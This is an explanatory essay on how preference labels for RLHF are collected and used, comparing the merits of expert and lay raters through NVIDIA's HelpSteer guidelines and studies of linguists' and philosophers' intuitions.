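# Rater expertise and rating instructions in preference labelling

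## What a preference label records

In preference labelling, a rater compares two language model outputs. The resulting preference label records which one the rater judged better, or that the rater judged them equal. Developers use these labels to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and to rank finished models, as the public leaderboard Arena does with its visitors' votes.

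Developers can often do without raters when a computer can check the answer, as with a sum or a program that has to pass tests. But much of what people want from language models can't be checked this way. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, give the example of an engaging story, whose pace and plot no program can verify. A person has to read two versions and choose the better one. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, adds that asking people to choose is practical because they can recognise the better of two answers with much less skill than they would need to write it.

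### From two outputs to a reward

Suppose a developer has two models answer the prompt "Why does ice float on water?" One returns a single sentence saying that ice is less dense than liquid water. The other returns a graceful paragraph that describes the open lattice water molecules form on freezing, mentions icebergs, and adds that nearly all liquids expand when they solidify. The last point is false, because most liquids shrink when they solidify.

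A rater receives both answers along with an instruction. Developers agree on its wording with the firms that supply raters, and according to Lambert, outsiders normally never see it. NVIDIA is an exception. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) includes the guidelines behind one of the company's datasets. Under these guidelines, raters weigh four properties in strict order: whether the response does what the prompt asked, whether it is correct, how well its format suits the content, and how clear it is. If they are unsure of a fact, they should search the internet. They then pick one of seven options: either response is slightly better, better or much better than the other, or neither is valid. The team left out a tie option to stop raters from avoiding a choice.

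Under these guidelines, raters should prefer the single sentence about ice, because both answers address the prompt and correctness ranks above clarity. But a rater who doesn't know that the remark about liquids is false, and doesn't check, will choose the paragraph in good faith. The resulting label has the same form as a well-informed one.

Three to five raters judged each pair independently. Wang and colleagues placed the verdicts on a scale from −3 to 3, kept the three most similar ones for each pair, and took their rounded average. They dropped pairs whose three remaining verdicts were more than two points apart, which removed 10% of the tasks. They also dropped the 22% of remaining pairs whose rounded average was zero, leaving 7,118 pairs. Each label used in training therefore summarizes several people's choices, and the training data excludes most of the pairs on which raters were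 split.

Nearly all developers then discard the strength of the preference as well, by Lambert's account, and keep only which response the raters chose and which they rejected. These pairs train a reward model. It is usually a language model whose last layer the developer has replaced with one that produces a single number, the reward. Nobody can observe the "true" reward of an answer, so training has to infer it from comparisons. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

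P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

P(A preferred to B) is the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B. The symbols rA and rB stand for the rewards of the two outputs, and exp is the exponential function, which raises e (about 2.718) to the power in the brackets. If the rewards are equal, the probability is one half. It rises to 0.73 if A's reward is one point higher than B's, and to 0.88 if it is two points higher. Adding 100 to both rewards does not change the probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, points out that comparisons can therefore determine only the differences between rewards. A high reward means that raters would probably prefer this answer to the others on offer, which may all be bad.

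Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices more probable. The penalty for each label is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, whether or not the rater was right. If the model already scores the correct sentence about ice two points above the flawed paragraph, the penalty is 0.13 for a label that favours the sentence and 2.13 for one that favours the paragraph. Training on the second label moves the two rewards closer together.

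In the last step, the developer trains a language model to produce outputs that earn a high reward. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives the standard version, which includes a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behaviour. If the raters tended to favour smooth paragraphs even when they contained mistakes, the language model would learn to produce such paragraphs at this step.

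### Agreement and truth

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference data are judgments made under instructions and time pressure, and that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. This section distinguishes the consistency of labels from their accuracy. Consistency is the agreement of raters with each other, or of one rater with himself when he repeats a judgment. Accuracy is the agreement of a label with the fact it is meant to report, where there is such a fact. Culbertson and Gross make the same distinction in *Are Linguists Better Subjects?*, a study of how people judge sentences, because the word "reliable" had confused the debate. Philosophers tend to use it to mean accuracy, while psychologists often use it to mean consistency.

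Raters can agree completely and still be wrong. If five people who have forgotten their school physics have two minutes to decide which answer to the ice question is more accurate, all five may well choose the paragraph, since they share the same gap in knowledge and the same respect for a confident tone. Hiring more people like them would not help. Their agreement would do harm, because under the Bradley-Terry formula, the larger the share of labels favouring the worse answer, the further the reward model scores it above the better one. The best-fitting reward gap is the logarithm of 3, about 1.1, if three labels in four favour one output, and about 2.2 if nine in ten do.

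If a group of raters is always accurate on questions of fact, it must also be consistent, because when two raters give opposite labels, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement alone doesn't show which one. When raters compare two poems, there may be no fact for the label to record, and then only consistency can be measured. James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, that low agreement may reflect real ambiguity in the material rather than poor work.

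Researchers usually report consistency as kappa, a statistic that the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. It takes the agreement between two raters, subtracts the agreement they would have reached by chance, and divides the result by the most they could have gained over chance. Say that two raters agree on 70% of pairs. If each of them picks the first output half of the time, chance alone gives 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 50%. Then

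kappa = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is much more common than the other. Two raters who each call 80% of outputs acceptable would agree on 68% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 70% gives a kappa of only 0.06.

Agreement in the NVIDIA data was much higher after filtering. Wang and colleagues measured it with a weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement between "much better" and "much worse" more than one between two slight preferences. Kappa was 0.489 on the raw verdicts. It rose to 0.843 after they removed outlying verdicts and pairs with a wide spread, and to 0.878 after they also removed pairs that averaged to zero. Much of that rise is automatic, because the filtering removed disagreements. The filtering may well produce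 cleaner training data, but 0.878 describes agreement on the remaining pairs, not how well people agree before filtering. It isn't evidence of accuracy either, since raters can agree because the guidelines are oversimplified or biased, as James observes.

### Criterion and threshold

Two raters can disagree without either being wrong, because a label depends on the criterion, which is the property the rater judges. Of the two answers about ice, the single sentence is more accurate, but the paragraph is better written. If raters are told only to pick the "better" answer, each has to choose a criterion, and two careful raters can return opposite labels.

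The criterion for "better" can also vary somewhat within a single dataset. For HelpSteer3-Preference, NVIDIA's later and larger collection, Wang and colleagues told raters of computer code to consider whether the code had enough comments and followed established style, and told raters working in languages other than English to mark down answers in the wrong language.

For the earlier dataset, Wang and colleagues collected a written reason with each choice and used a language model to sort the reasons by topic. About 78% discussed helpfulness, 61% correctness, 30% coherence and 24% length. Only 6% mentioned manner, such as friendliness or persuasiveness. The team took this as a sign that its guidelines had kept raters focused on substance. The reasons are some evidence of that, but weaker than they seem, because a rater swayed by the prose can sincerely write that the answer was "more informative".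 The reward model then reduces whatever criteria the raters applied to one number. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cautions that pooling many people's comparisons yields a single aggregate score, which nobody should mistake for a neutral human preference.

Two raters who both judge accuracy can still disagree about whether the paragraph about ice is acceptable. One requires the main explanation to be right and labels it acceptable, while the other requires every statement to be true and labels it unacceptable. They agree about the physics, and would also agree that the single sentence is more accurate than the paragraph. They differ in their threshold, which is how much of the property a rater requires before giving a certain label.

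Comparing two outputs avoids this problem only if the label records nothing except the winner. Labels that also record how much better the winner is require thresholds again. The HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines rule out "slightly better" where the responses differ in correctness. They reserve "much better" for cases such as one correct answer against an incorrect one, and "better" for cases such as a weaker response that is still appropriate. Under these guidelines, a rater could treat a sound explanation with one false aside as either incorrect or appropriate but flawed. This choice can affect training. In one HelpSteer2-Preference experiment, Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, so a "much better" pair counted 1.5 times as much as a "better" pair. That version scored 92.7 on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, compared with 91.5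 for the version without this weighting.

Whole groups of raters may differ in this way. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from one supplier, Scale AI, mostly chose "better", while those from another, Translated, more often hedged with "slightly better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the suppliers may have trained their raters differently, or that the prompts in other languages were easier, so the responses differed less. Neither explanation fits neatly. Scale AI's raters had hedged similarly in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the code prompts, on which raters gave firm verdicts, came from the same source as the multilingual prompts, on which they hedged. A difference in threshold is plausible, but the data do not separate it from other possible causes.

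### Who the raters are

A domain expert is a rater with training or professional experience in the subject of the output. A lay rater has neither, and may be a crowdworker or an ordinary user. A trained annotator is someone a developer or supplier has taught to do the rating task, whatever else they know. For the first HelpSteer dataset, annotators took a training course and did trial assignments, and only those who passed could join. Wang and colleagues later also required subject expertise for parts of HelpSteer3-Preference. Annotators needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics, and work experience in software engineering for code. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part.

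Supplying experts to train AI has become an industry. 60 Minutes' *Artificial intelligence and the future of work* featured Mercor, a company with more than 100,000 freelancers who train AI using their professional knowledge. One of them, the music producer Robbie Hiser, described receiving two versions of the same lyric and giving feedback on them. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters offer a civil rights attorney up to $400 an hour for training work. At that rate, a developer has good reason to ask what expertise adds to the label.

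These kinds of rater overlap, because a person can know a subject without knowing the task, or the task without the subject. Imagine a physicist told to judge only factual correctness. She sees at once that the remark about freezing liquids is false, but she also marks down the one-sentence answer for not mentioning hydrogen bonds, although the instruction didn't ask her to judge completeness. A practised annotator with no physics would avoid that mistake because he knows to check each statement and ignore the polish, but he will catch the false remark only if he thinks to look up a claim that sounds reasonable.

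Linguists and philosophers were arguing about who can best judge sentences well before anyone trained language models on preferences. The philosopher Michael Devitt holds that linguists are the best judges because good theory informs their intuitions, while Culbertson and Gross reply that what matters is a minimal grasp of the judging task. For language model outputs, the dispute is about who should judge and what developers should ask them to judge.

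## The case that experts judge better

Much of the evidence in linguistics consists of intuitions, such as the quick judgment that a sentence sounds wrong. Linguists have often relied on their own. Critics object that people with a theory to defend tend to hear what the theory predicts. Despite this objection, Devitt thinks linguists should prefer their own intuitions.

### Devitt's argument

Devitt (2012), in *Intuitions*, begins with a palaeontologist who sees a bit of white stone sticking out of grey rock and immediately thinks "a pig's jawbone". She may be unable to explain how she knows, but most people would still trust her judgement over a passer-by's because she has spent years studying old bones.

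Devitt holds that intuitions in general are ordinary judgments about the world, based on experience. On his view, they differ from other judgments only in that they are fast and involve little or no conscious reasoning.

His second step is to argue that all such judgments are theory-laden, meaning that the judge's existing beliefs about the subject shape them. This applies to the passer-by, who has rough ideas about stones and bones, as well as to the palaeontologist. A researcher who turns to lay people to escape the influence of theory therefore gets judgments shaped by folk theory instead.

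The third step is that better theory makes quick judgments more reliable. People trust a physicist's hunch about how objects move more than a lay person's, because lay hunches about physics are notoriously bad. Devitt also cites the psychologist Edward Wisniewski's observation that researchers who study behaviour experimentally develop intuitions that are more likely to hold up when tested.

Devitt argues that this also applies to language, though it is less obvious there because every native speaker has mastered English, and a linguist might seem to have no advantage in judging an English sentence. He compares native speakers to touch typists. A typist asked which finger types "k" probably has no immediate answer. He has to type the letter, or imagine typing it, and notice which finger moves. His skill supplies him with good data, but he has to draw the conclusion himself. Similarly, a native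 speaker hears and produces sentences all day but may reflect on them rarely or badly. A linguist who speaks the language has the same data and a better theory for interpreting them. Devitt concludes that researchers who use intuitions as evidence should give more weight to those of linguists.

*Linguistic Intuition and Calibration* (Maynes, 2012) includes the sentence "More people have been to Russia than I have," which suits this argument well, although Maynes doesn't accept Devitt's view. People tend to find the sentence perfectly acceptable at first. But "more people" needs a second group of people for comparison, and "I have" doesn't provide one. Someone who knows what a comparison requires has a reason to look for the missing group, which a merely fluent reader can easily overlook.

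### The voice of competence

Devitt argues against a view he calls the "voice of competence", which he attributes to Noam Chomsky and the linguists who follow him. On this view, a specialised language faculty in the mind contains the principles of the speaker's grammar, and intuitions about sentences come directly from it. Speakers would need no theory to judge a sentence, because knowing the language would give them privileged access to the facts about it.

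Whom to ask depends on which of these views is right. If the voice of competence view is right, linguists have no advantage over other native speakers, and their theories may even distort their judgements. Devitt (2014), in *Linguistic Intuitions and Cognitive Penetrability*, repeats Edouard Machery and Stephen Stich's example of this danger. The linguists Lasnik and Saito held that "Why do you think that he left?" is ambiguous, while Aoun and colleagues held that it is not. The ambiguity followed from Lasnik and Saito's theory but not from that of Aoun's group.

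Devitt's main objection to the "voice of competence" view is that nobody has explained in detail how principles in the language faculty would produce a judgment about a sentence. He adds that children learn to speak in early childhood but cannot judge sentences until middle childhood, which suggests that speaking and judging are separate abilities. His own explanation relies only on the general capacity for judgment that everyone already accepts.

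But Devitt's account isn't necessarily right if the voice of competence account is wrong. Gross, in *Linguistic Intuitions*, describes another possibility. The language faculty might fail to find a structure for a sentence, and this failure might lead the speaker to judge the sentence unacceptable. The speaker would then reach the judgment without a theory and without the faculty supplying its content. Gross also points out that Devitt's view predicts that judgments will diverge with training. He and Culbertson tested this prediction, and their results did not support it.

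Devitt's evidence that linguists judge better is fairly thin. He cites a 1973 experiment by Spencer, whose participants considered 150 sentences that linguists had classed as clearly acceptable or clearly unacceptable. The participants disagreed with the linguists about 73 of the sentences or found them unclear. Devitt thinks the linguists were surely right about many such sentences. People who had taken at least one course in generative grammar also agreed with the linguists more than people who had not. But these results measure only agreement, and they would be the same if linguists had learned to misjudge sentences and taught their students to do the same.

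The dispute over "Why do you think that he left?" is a problem for the third step too. Both groups were experts, and they can't both have been right. Theory improves a judgment only if the theory is good on the point in question. Devitt largely accepts this. He trusts linguists because he thinks linguistic theory is in good condition, far better than theories of meaning. He also wants researchers to test everyone's intuitions, including the experts', against how people use language. Maynes calls this kind of test calibration and compares it to pointing an early telescope at nearby objects, which the astronomer can inspect by other means, before trusting what it shows of the Moon.

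### When quick judgments become skilled

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein studied when experience produces good quick judgments and when it produces only confidence. Kahneman had spent much of his career demonstrating errors of intuition. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting crews, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would go and carried it out if they saw no problem. They expected to disagree, but after several years of comparing their views they settled on two conditions for skilled intuition (Kahneman and Klein, 2009, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*).

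First, the situation must contain regular cues, or signs that reliably go with what the person is trying to judge. Second, the person must have had the chance to learn these cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care are one example. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. Researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified the cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

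Experience without these conditions can be useless or harmful. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right, and that it is safer to consider how regular the environment is and how the judge learned its regularities.

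Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that the nature of the task explains much of the conflict in earlier research on experts. Studies that found experts impressive had mostly looked at fields such as physics, while those that found them poor had mostly looked at judgments of human behaviour. By Kahneman and Klein's account, Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, chess masters, accountants and grain inspectors, among others, and poor performance among groups such as stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists because they did well at some tasks and badly at others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under conditions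 that researchers can specify.

Whether these conditions hold depends on the rating task. An experienced programmer's quick judgment of which of two programs works should be good, because a given bug tends to cause the same failure each time and she has seen thousands of programs fail within seconds of starting them. But a developer needs this judgment least, because anyone can run the two programs. She is more useful on matters that a test may miss, such as whether the code will be easy to change later. However, she has received much slower feedback on those, so there is less reason to trust her first impression.

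Suppose two outputs propose different diagnoses for the same symptoms. Kahneman and Klein count medicine as a field with fairly regular cues, but feedback varies with the illness. A hospital doctor who suspects sepsis will soon find out whether she was right. A family doctor who tells a patient not to worry about a headache may never hear that another doctor found something serious. Even when they get feedback, experts don't always make the best use of the cues. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgments with those of formulas, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas did better in 63 studies and the clinicians in eight, with no difference in 65. The formulas had a large advantage in detecting throat infections, among other tasks. A medical degree is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on any particular kind of diagnosis. These studies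 didn't test lay people, so they don't strengthen the case for lay raters.

The third task is to choose the better of two poems. A poet has had plenty of practice and perhaps plenty of feedback, but the feedback consisted of other people's opinions. It can teach her what editors and fellow poets like, which might make her labels highly consistent with theirs without making them accurate, if there is any fact about which poem is better. She still has an advantage on narrower questions, such as whether a line breaks the metre or whether an image that seems fresh to a lay reader has appeared in hundreds of poems.

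Rating model outputs is also a new task for most experts. A doctor who learned her cues from patients now has to judge paragraphs about patients. She usually doesn't find out whether her labels were correct, so a thousand of them may teach her little about labelling. Kahneman was especially interested in professionals who use their knowledge for a purpose they didn't acquire it for, because they can be overconfident without noticing that the task has changed.

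### The expertise defence in philosophy

Philosophers also rely on intuitions. They describe an imaginary case, ask a question such as whether someone in it acted wrongly, and use the answer to test a theory. In the early 2000s, experimental philosophers began putting such cases to the public. They found that irrelevant factors, such as the order in which people read the cases, influenced the answers. The most popular reply, according to *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (Horvath and Wiegmann, 2021), was the "expertise defence". It holds that philosophers are experts in their field, as mathematicians are in theirs, so the public's mistakes are weak evidence about trained philosophers' judgments. Tobia and his co-authors say the defence requires philosophers' intuitions to differ from other people's and to be less susceptible to irrelevant factors.

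Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested whether the order in which moral dilemmas appear affects philosophers' judgments less than other people's. They used pairs of dilemmas, including two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, someone saves five people by diverting a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a person into the trolley's path. Readers who see Push first are more likely to judge the two acts equally bad. Order affected professional philosophers about as much as it did two comparison groups.

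The order in which philosophers read the Switch and Push cases also influenced the principles they endorsed afterwards. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing one person as a means of saving others is worse than killing one as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who read Switch first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read Push first.

A second study was meant to give expertise the best chance of reducing bias. In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They chose famous scenarios so that philosophers could recognise them and guard against the bias. They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other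 ways of describing the case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering.

Each participant rated Switch and either Push or a version called Drop, in which a lever drops a person into the path of the boxcar that replaced the trolley. Across all participants, 24% rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, and 45% did so when Push came first. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Philosophers showed slightly smaller order effects, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ethics specialists, if anything, showed larger order effects than other philosophers. Among the specialists, 26% rated the two cases the same when Switch came first and 56% did so in the other order, compared with 42% and 52% of the other philosophers. That difference was not statistically significant either.

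The study also included a framing test that Amos Tversky and Kahneman made famous. In it, a disease will kill 800 people unless the authorities act. One programme will save 200 people for certain, and the other has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read the same outcomes described as the number of people who would die. The table shows the share who chose the gamble in the first scenario they saw, which was either this one or a similar one about a nuclear accident.

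| Participants | Wording: people "die" | Wording: people "saved" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophers | 79% | 32% | 47 points |
| Other academics | 83% | 43% | 40 points |

The difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance. Asking people to reflect roughly doubled the time they took over the trolley cases, but it did not reduce the effects of order or framing. Familiarity with the scenarios and self-declared expertise in them did not reduce these effects either.

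Horvath and Wiegmann looked for a wider range of biases. In a preregistered experiment, they gave moral philosophers and lay people five scenarios, each with a different framing effect. In one, Carl can make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants read either that the five would be saved or that the fisherman would be killed, and then judged whether Carl should make the noises.

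Across all five scenarios, framing had a significant effect on both groups, and the effect was somewhat but not significantly larger for lay people. On the strict criterion, philosophers showed a significant effect only in the scenario modelled on the disease problem, while lay people showed one there and in the shark case. Horvath and Wiegmann took the shark result as a sign that philosophers have a real advantage in some cases. In the comments on their article, Schwitzgebel asked whether they had corrected for testing several effects at once. Wiegmann answered that they had not, and that the shark result would no longer be significant if they did.

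Defenders of philosophical expertise argue, among other things, that only philosophers with settled views on a case count as experts on it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this and found that philosophers who said they had held stable opinions beforehand showed order effects at least as large as those of other philosophers.

Another answer is that the framing effects aren't mistakes. The psychologist David Mandel suggests that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which may make it sensible to prefer the certain option under that wording. But participants should read the wording the same way in the second scenario they see, and there their answers moved towards those that people gave under the opposite wording, as if they had anchored on the first scenario. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also argue that experts who know the puzzle should know that the numbers are meant to be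 exact.

The most promising answer is that philosophers resist only particular biases in particular circumstances. Horvath and Wiegmann think someone might show this with enough data, but they say it would do little to support the original defence, because nobody can tell by reflection alone which biases those will be. Philosophers may also be better at reasoning than at having intuitions. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite one study in which philosophers did unusually well on maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and another in which philosophy graduate students evaluated arguments better than comparison groups did.

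*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a survey of 4,087 philosophers from 96 countries, found that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think philosophical training contributes to it. Given what Kahneman and Klein report about confidence, the philosophers' belief is little evidence that they are right.

These experiments are strong evidence against the claim that training in a subject protects people from bias in general. They are weaker evidence against the claim that experts judge well where they have been able to learn from their mistakes, because philosophers don't get feedback showing that their verdicts on trolley problems were wrong. Under Kahneman and Klein's conditions, we should expect experience with such problems to produce little skill.

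### Errors a lay rater cannot see

The case for using experts to rate language model outputs needs little of Devitt's theory of intuition beyond the example of the palaeontologist and the white stone. Similarly, some errors in outputs are visible only to people who know the subject, and a rater who can't see an error can't mark an output down for it. Klein's school of research looks for such features, which are "obvious to experts but invisible to novices".

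A physicist would spot the false remark about freezing liquids in the answer on ice, but to a lay rater it looks like the true statements around it. To be sure of catching it, a lay rater would have to check every statement, including the ones that seem obvious, and probably won't do that with dozens of pairs to rate.

The argument casts doubt on a common reason for collecting preference labels, that people can recognise a better answer more easily than they can write one. This is plausible when the worse answer is a dull story or a rude reply, but much less so when it contains a wrong drug dose and is otherwise better written.

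Devitt concedes that he is very confident in ordinary speakers when they only have to say which of two strings of words is worse. Preference labelling also asks raters to compare two texts, but the strings he has in mind differ in a single feature. Two answers to a medical question can differ in their facts, length, tone and layout all at once, and a lay rater may notice every difference except the one in the facts.

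So the expert's advantage should be greatest where outputs contain factual errors that take training to notice. Her training doesn't make her a better judge of which of two correct explanations a twelve-year-old would find easier to follow. Even on factual questions, Devitt would treat her judgment as a shortcut that others can use instead of checking the evidence directly. The palaeontologist's colleagues can dig out and examine the stone, and a developer who doubts the physicist's label can look up what liquids do when they freeze.

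## The case that understanding the task matters more than theory

If good theory improves linguistic intuitions, as Devitt holds, people who know more linguistics should be better judges of sentences. Culbertson and Gross tested this prediction in 2009. They found no benefit from further training in linguistics above a low level of experience. They think the least consistent judges lacked an understanding of the task.

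### Two ways for a sentence to be bad

Linguists distinguish acceptability from grammaticality. A sentence is acceptable if it sounds natural to a speaker who could use it in suitable circumstances, and grammatical if the language's grammar permits it. Most sentences have both properties or neither. An exception is "The mouse the cat the dog saw chased ate." Linguists find it as unacceptable as everyone else does, but they count it as grammatical.

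Building the sentence in stages makes the reason easier to see. English allows "The mouse ate", and a speaker can specify which mouse by putting a clause after the noun, as in "The mouse the cat chased ate." No rule forbids specifying which cat in the same way, and doing so produces the full sentence. Linguists call this centre-embedding and blame the limits of memory for how bad it sounds, since a reader meets three nouns in a row before the first verb.

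Linguists normally infer grammaticality from acceptability and whatever else they know, so a linguist who calls the mouse sentence grammatical is stating a conclusion. Culbertson and Gross would not be surprised if linguists drew such conclusions better than other people, but they don't see this as a reason to prefer linguists as experimental subjects. They wanted to know whether linguists' judgments of acceptability are better evidence about the grammar than other people's.

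People can also be wrong about acceptability. Someone may reject "The horse walked past the barn fell" as a sentence she could never use, then change her mind after reading "The horse that was walked past the barn fell." Years of practice might make linguists better at imagining such readings, so Devitt's claim could have turned out true of acceptability as well.

### Four groups and 73 sentences

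Culbertson and Gross gave a questionnaire to 42 people. Seven had doctorates in linguistics and worked on syntax, the study of how words combine into sentences, or had substantial research experience in it. Another 17 were students who had taken at least one class in generative syntax, the approach Chomsky founded. Eleven were students with experience in other parts of cognitive science who had never studied syntax. The last seven had a college education and no background in cognitive science. The linguists were between 25 and 64 years old and the last group between 24 and 61, so age probably doesn't explain any difference between them.

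The 73 sentences came from an introductory linguistics class and a textbook. About a third were grammatical, a third ungrammatical and a third questionable. They included "All hell is about to break loose" and "Sharon asked what he think that he will eat for lunch."

Under the instructions, a sentence sounded good if subjects "would or could say it under appropriate circumstances" and bad if they could think of no situation in which they would say it. They were to ignore the rules of "proper English" they had learned at school, so someone who might say "Mary never goes nowhere", for instance, should not mark it down for its double negative. Subjects had 15 minutes to give their immediate reactions on a scale of 1 (perfect), 2 (okay), 3 (awkward) and 4 (terrible).

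To measure consistency, the researchers calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of people. It compares the order in which two people rank the same items. A value of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The measure largely ignores how harsh or lenient each person is, because a harsh judge and a lenient one can still rank the sentences in the same order. The table gives the average correlations, with agreement within each group on the diagonal.

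| | Linguists | Some syntax | Other cognitive science | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguists | 0.482 | | | |
| Some syntax | 0.450 | 0.428 | | |
| Other cognitive science | 0.470 | 0.464 | 0.495 | |
| Neither | 0.283 | 0.281 | 0.302 | 0.201 |

Students who had never studied syntax agreed with the linguists about as much as the linguists agreed with each other. Only the group with no background in cognitive science differed from the others, and 30% of the pairs within that group showed no significant correlation.

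Culbertson and Gross call these figures average correlations in their text but label them r² in their tables, which would make them squared correlations. If the tables are right, the typical correlation was nearer 0.69 between two linguists and nearer 0.45 between two people in the last group. This changes the estimated strength of agreement, but not which group agreed least.

People in the last group also agreed more with the linguists than with each other. This would happen if they were making the same judgment as everyone else but with more individual variation. Their average correlation with the linguists should then be about the square root of 0.201 × 0.482, or 0.31, which is close to the observed 0.283. If they had shared some other idea of what makes a sentence good, they would have agreed with each other and not with the linguists.

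### What the last group lacked

These figures measure consistency, but Culbertson and Gross use them to argue against Devitt's claim, which is about accuracy. The linguists and both groups of students agreed fairly well. If all of them were wrong, the more accurate judges would have to be among the seven people who could hardly agree with each other. That is hard to believe, and it would refute Devitt anyway, because the linguists would be among those who were wrong. The argument is good, but correlations of this size don't rule out that linguists are slightly more accurate than the students.

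Devitt might answer that the last group knew too little theory and the other three knew enough. But the students in the third group had not studied syntax either, and it is unclear why a course in another branch of cognitive science would have taught them any. Culbertson and Gross think these students knew how to interpret the question because they had probably taken part in similar experiments or read about them. In support of this, some subjects said in conversation that they had rejected sentences when they thought of a better wording or would have avoided one of the words.

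The physicist who marks down a correct answer about ice for leaving out hydrogen bonds makes the same kind of mistake.

The wording of the instructions may have contributed to the problem, since people asked whether they "would or could say" a sentence are likely to consult their own taste. In a footnote, Culbertson and Gross consider asking whether the subject would or could understand the sentence. That might have excluded personal preferences, but subjects would then have accepted sentences such as "She seems sleeping", which is ungrammatical but easy to understand.

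The evidence for task knowledge is thin. It depends on comparing seven linguists with seven people who had not studied cognitive science. Nobody recorded who had done such tasks before, and students of cognitive science may differ from other people in other ways. Most importantly, everyone received the same instructions. If misunderstanding was the problem, a little training, fuller instructions or some practice sentences should make the judgments of people without cognitive science more like those of the other groups. Culbertson and Gross suggest such a test but did not run it. There is some reason to doubt that these changes would help. In *Judgment Data*, a guide to research methods, Schütze and Sprouse report a consensus among experienced experimenters that the exact wording of instructions matters relatively little for acceptability judgments, though they add that few people have tested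 this.

### Devitt's reply

Devitt published two objections to the experiment in 2010. Gross and Culbertson, in *Revisited Linguistic Intuitions*, answered them the following year.

He objected first that the groups may have understood "sounds good" differently. What counts as acceptable depends on context, just as a bottle of wine may be acceptable with dinner but not for feeding a baby. When a researcher asks whether a sentence sounds good, students may assume she means grammaticality, while linguists may recognise Chomsky's technical notion of acceptability. The groups would then have answered different questions, and their agreement would not show that they were equally good at answering either.

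Gross and Culbertson reply that they defined the phrase as soon as they used it, so the students would have had to ignore the definition to misunderstand it. They add that the sentences the students consider grammatical may be nearly the same as the ones the students would say, in which case the misunderstanding would hardly matter.

But the last group read the same definition and apparently didn't follow it. Gross and Culbertson therefore amend their earlier explanation to allow that these subjects may have understood the definition but failed to apply it, for example by imagining too few situations in which they might say the sentence. If so, a clear definition isn't always enough, and a rater may need practice using it.

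Devitt also objected that harder sentences would separate linguists from other people, such as "The horse raced past the barn fell." This means that a horse fell after someone raced it past the barn, but most readers take "raced" as the main verb and get stuck at "fell". Gross and Culbertson reply that linguists get stuck too. They invite readers to try "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb, and "The government plans to raise taxes were defeated." Most sentences of this kind mislead the two of them even though they know the trick. A linguist may be better at working out the right structure afterwards, but that takes conscious reflection, so it isn't an intuition by Devitt's definition.

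His other example is "Who do you wanna kiss you this time?" Linguists hold that "want to" can't shrink to "wanna" here, because someone other than "you" would do the kissing. Gross and Culbertson cite tests in which ordinary speakers almost always rejected such sentences, although a few had used some in speech. They also cite the psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Colin Phillips, who had spent years asking volunteers to judge the sentences in their own papers because journal referees demanded it. Both report that the volunteers rarely surprised them.

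Devitt's objection is stronger outside linguistics. Everyone in the experiment already spoke English, so they mainly had to learn the task. But someone comparing two answers about drug doses may understand the task perfectly and still not know the right dose.

Part of the disagreement was over what Devitt had claimed. He explained that he had meant intuitions about grammaticality, but argued that an advantage there should carry over to acceptability, because grammaticality is part of what makes people accept a sentence and linguists are presumably no worse than others at judging the rest. Gross and Culbertson answer with centre-embedding. A linguist may see at once that a sentence like the one about the mouse is grammatical and still be no more able to use it than anyone else, so her extra knowledge changes her judgment of its grammaticality but not her judgment of its acceptability.

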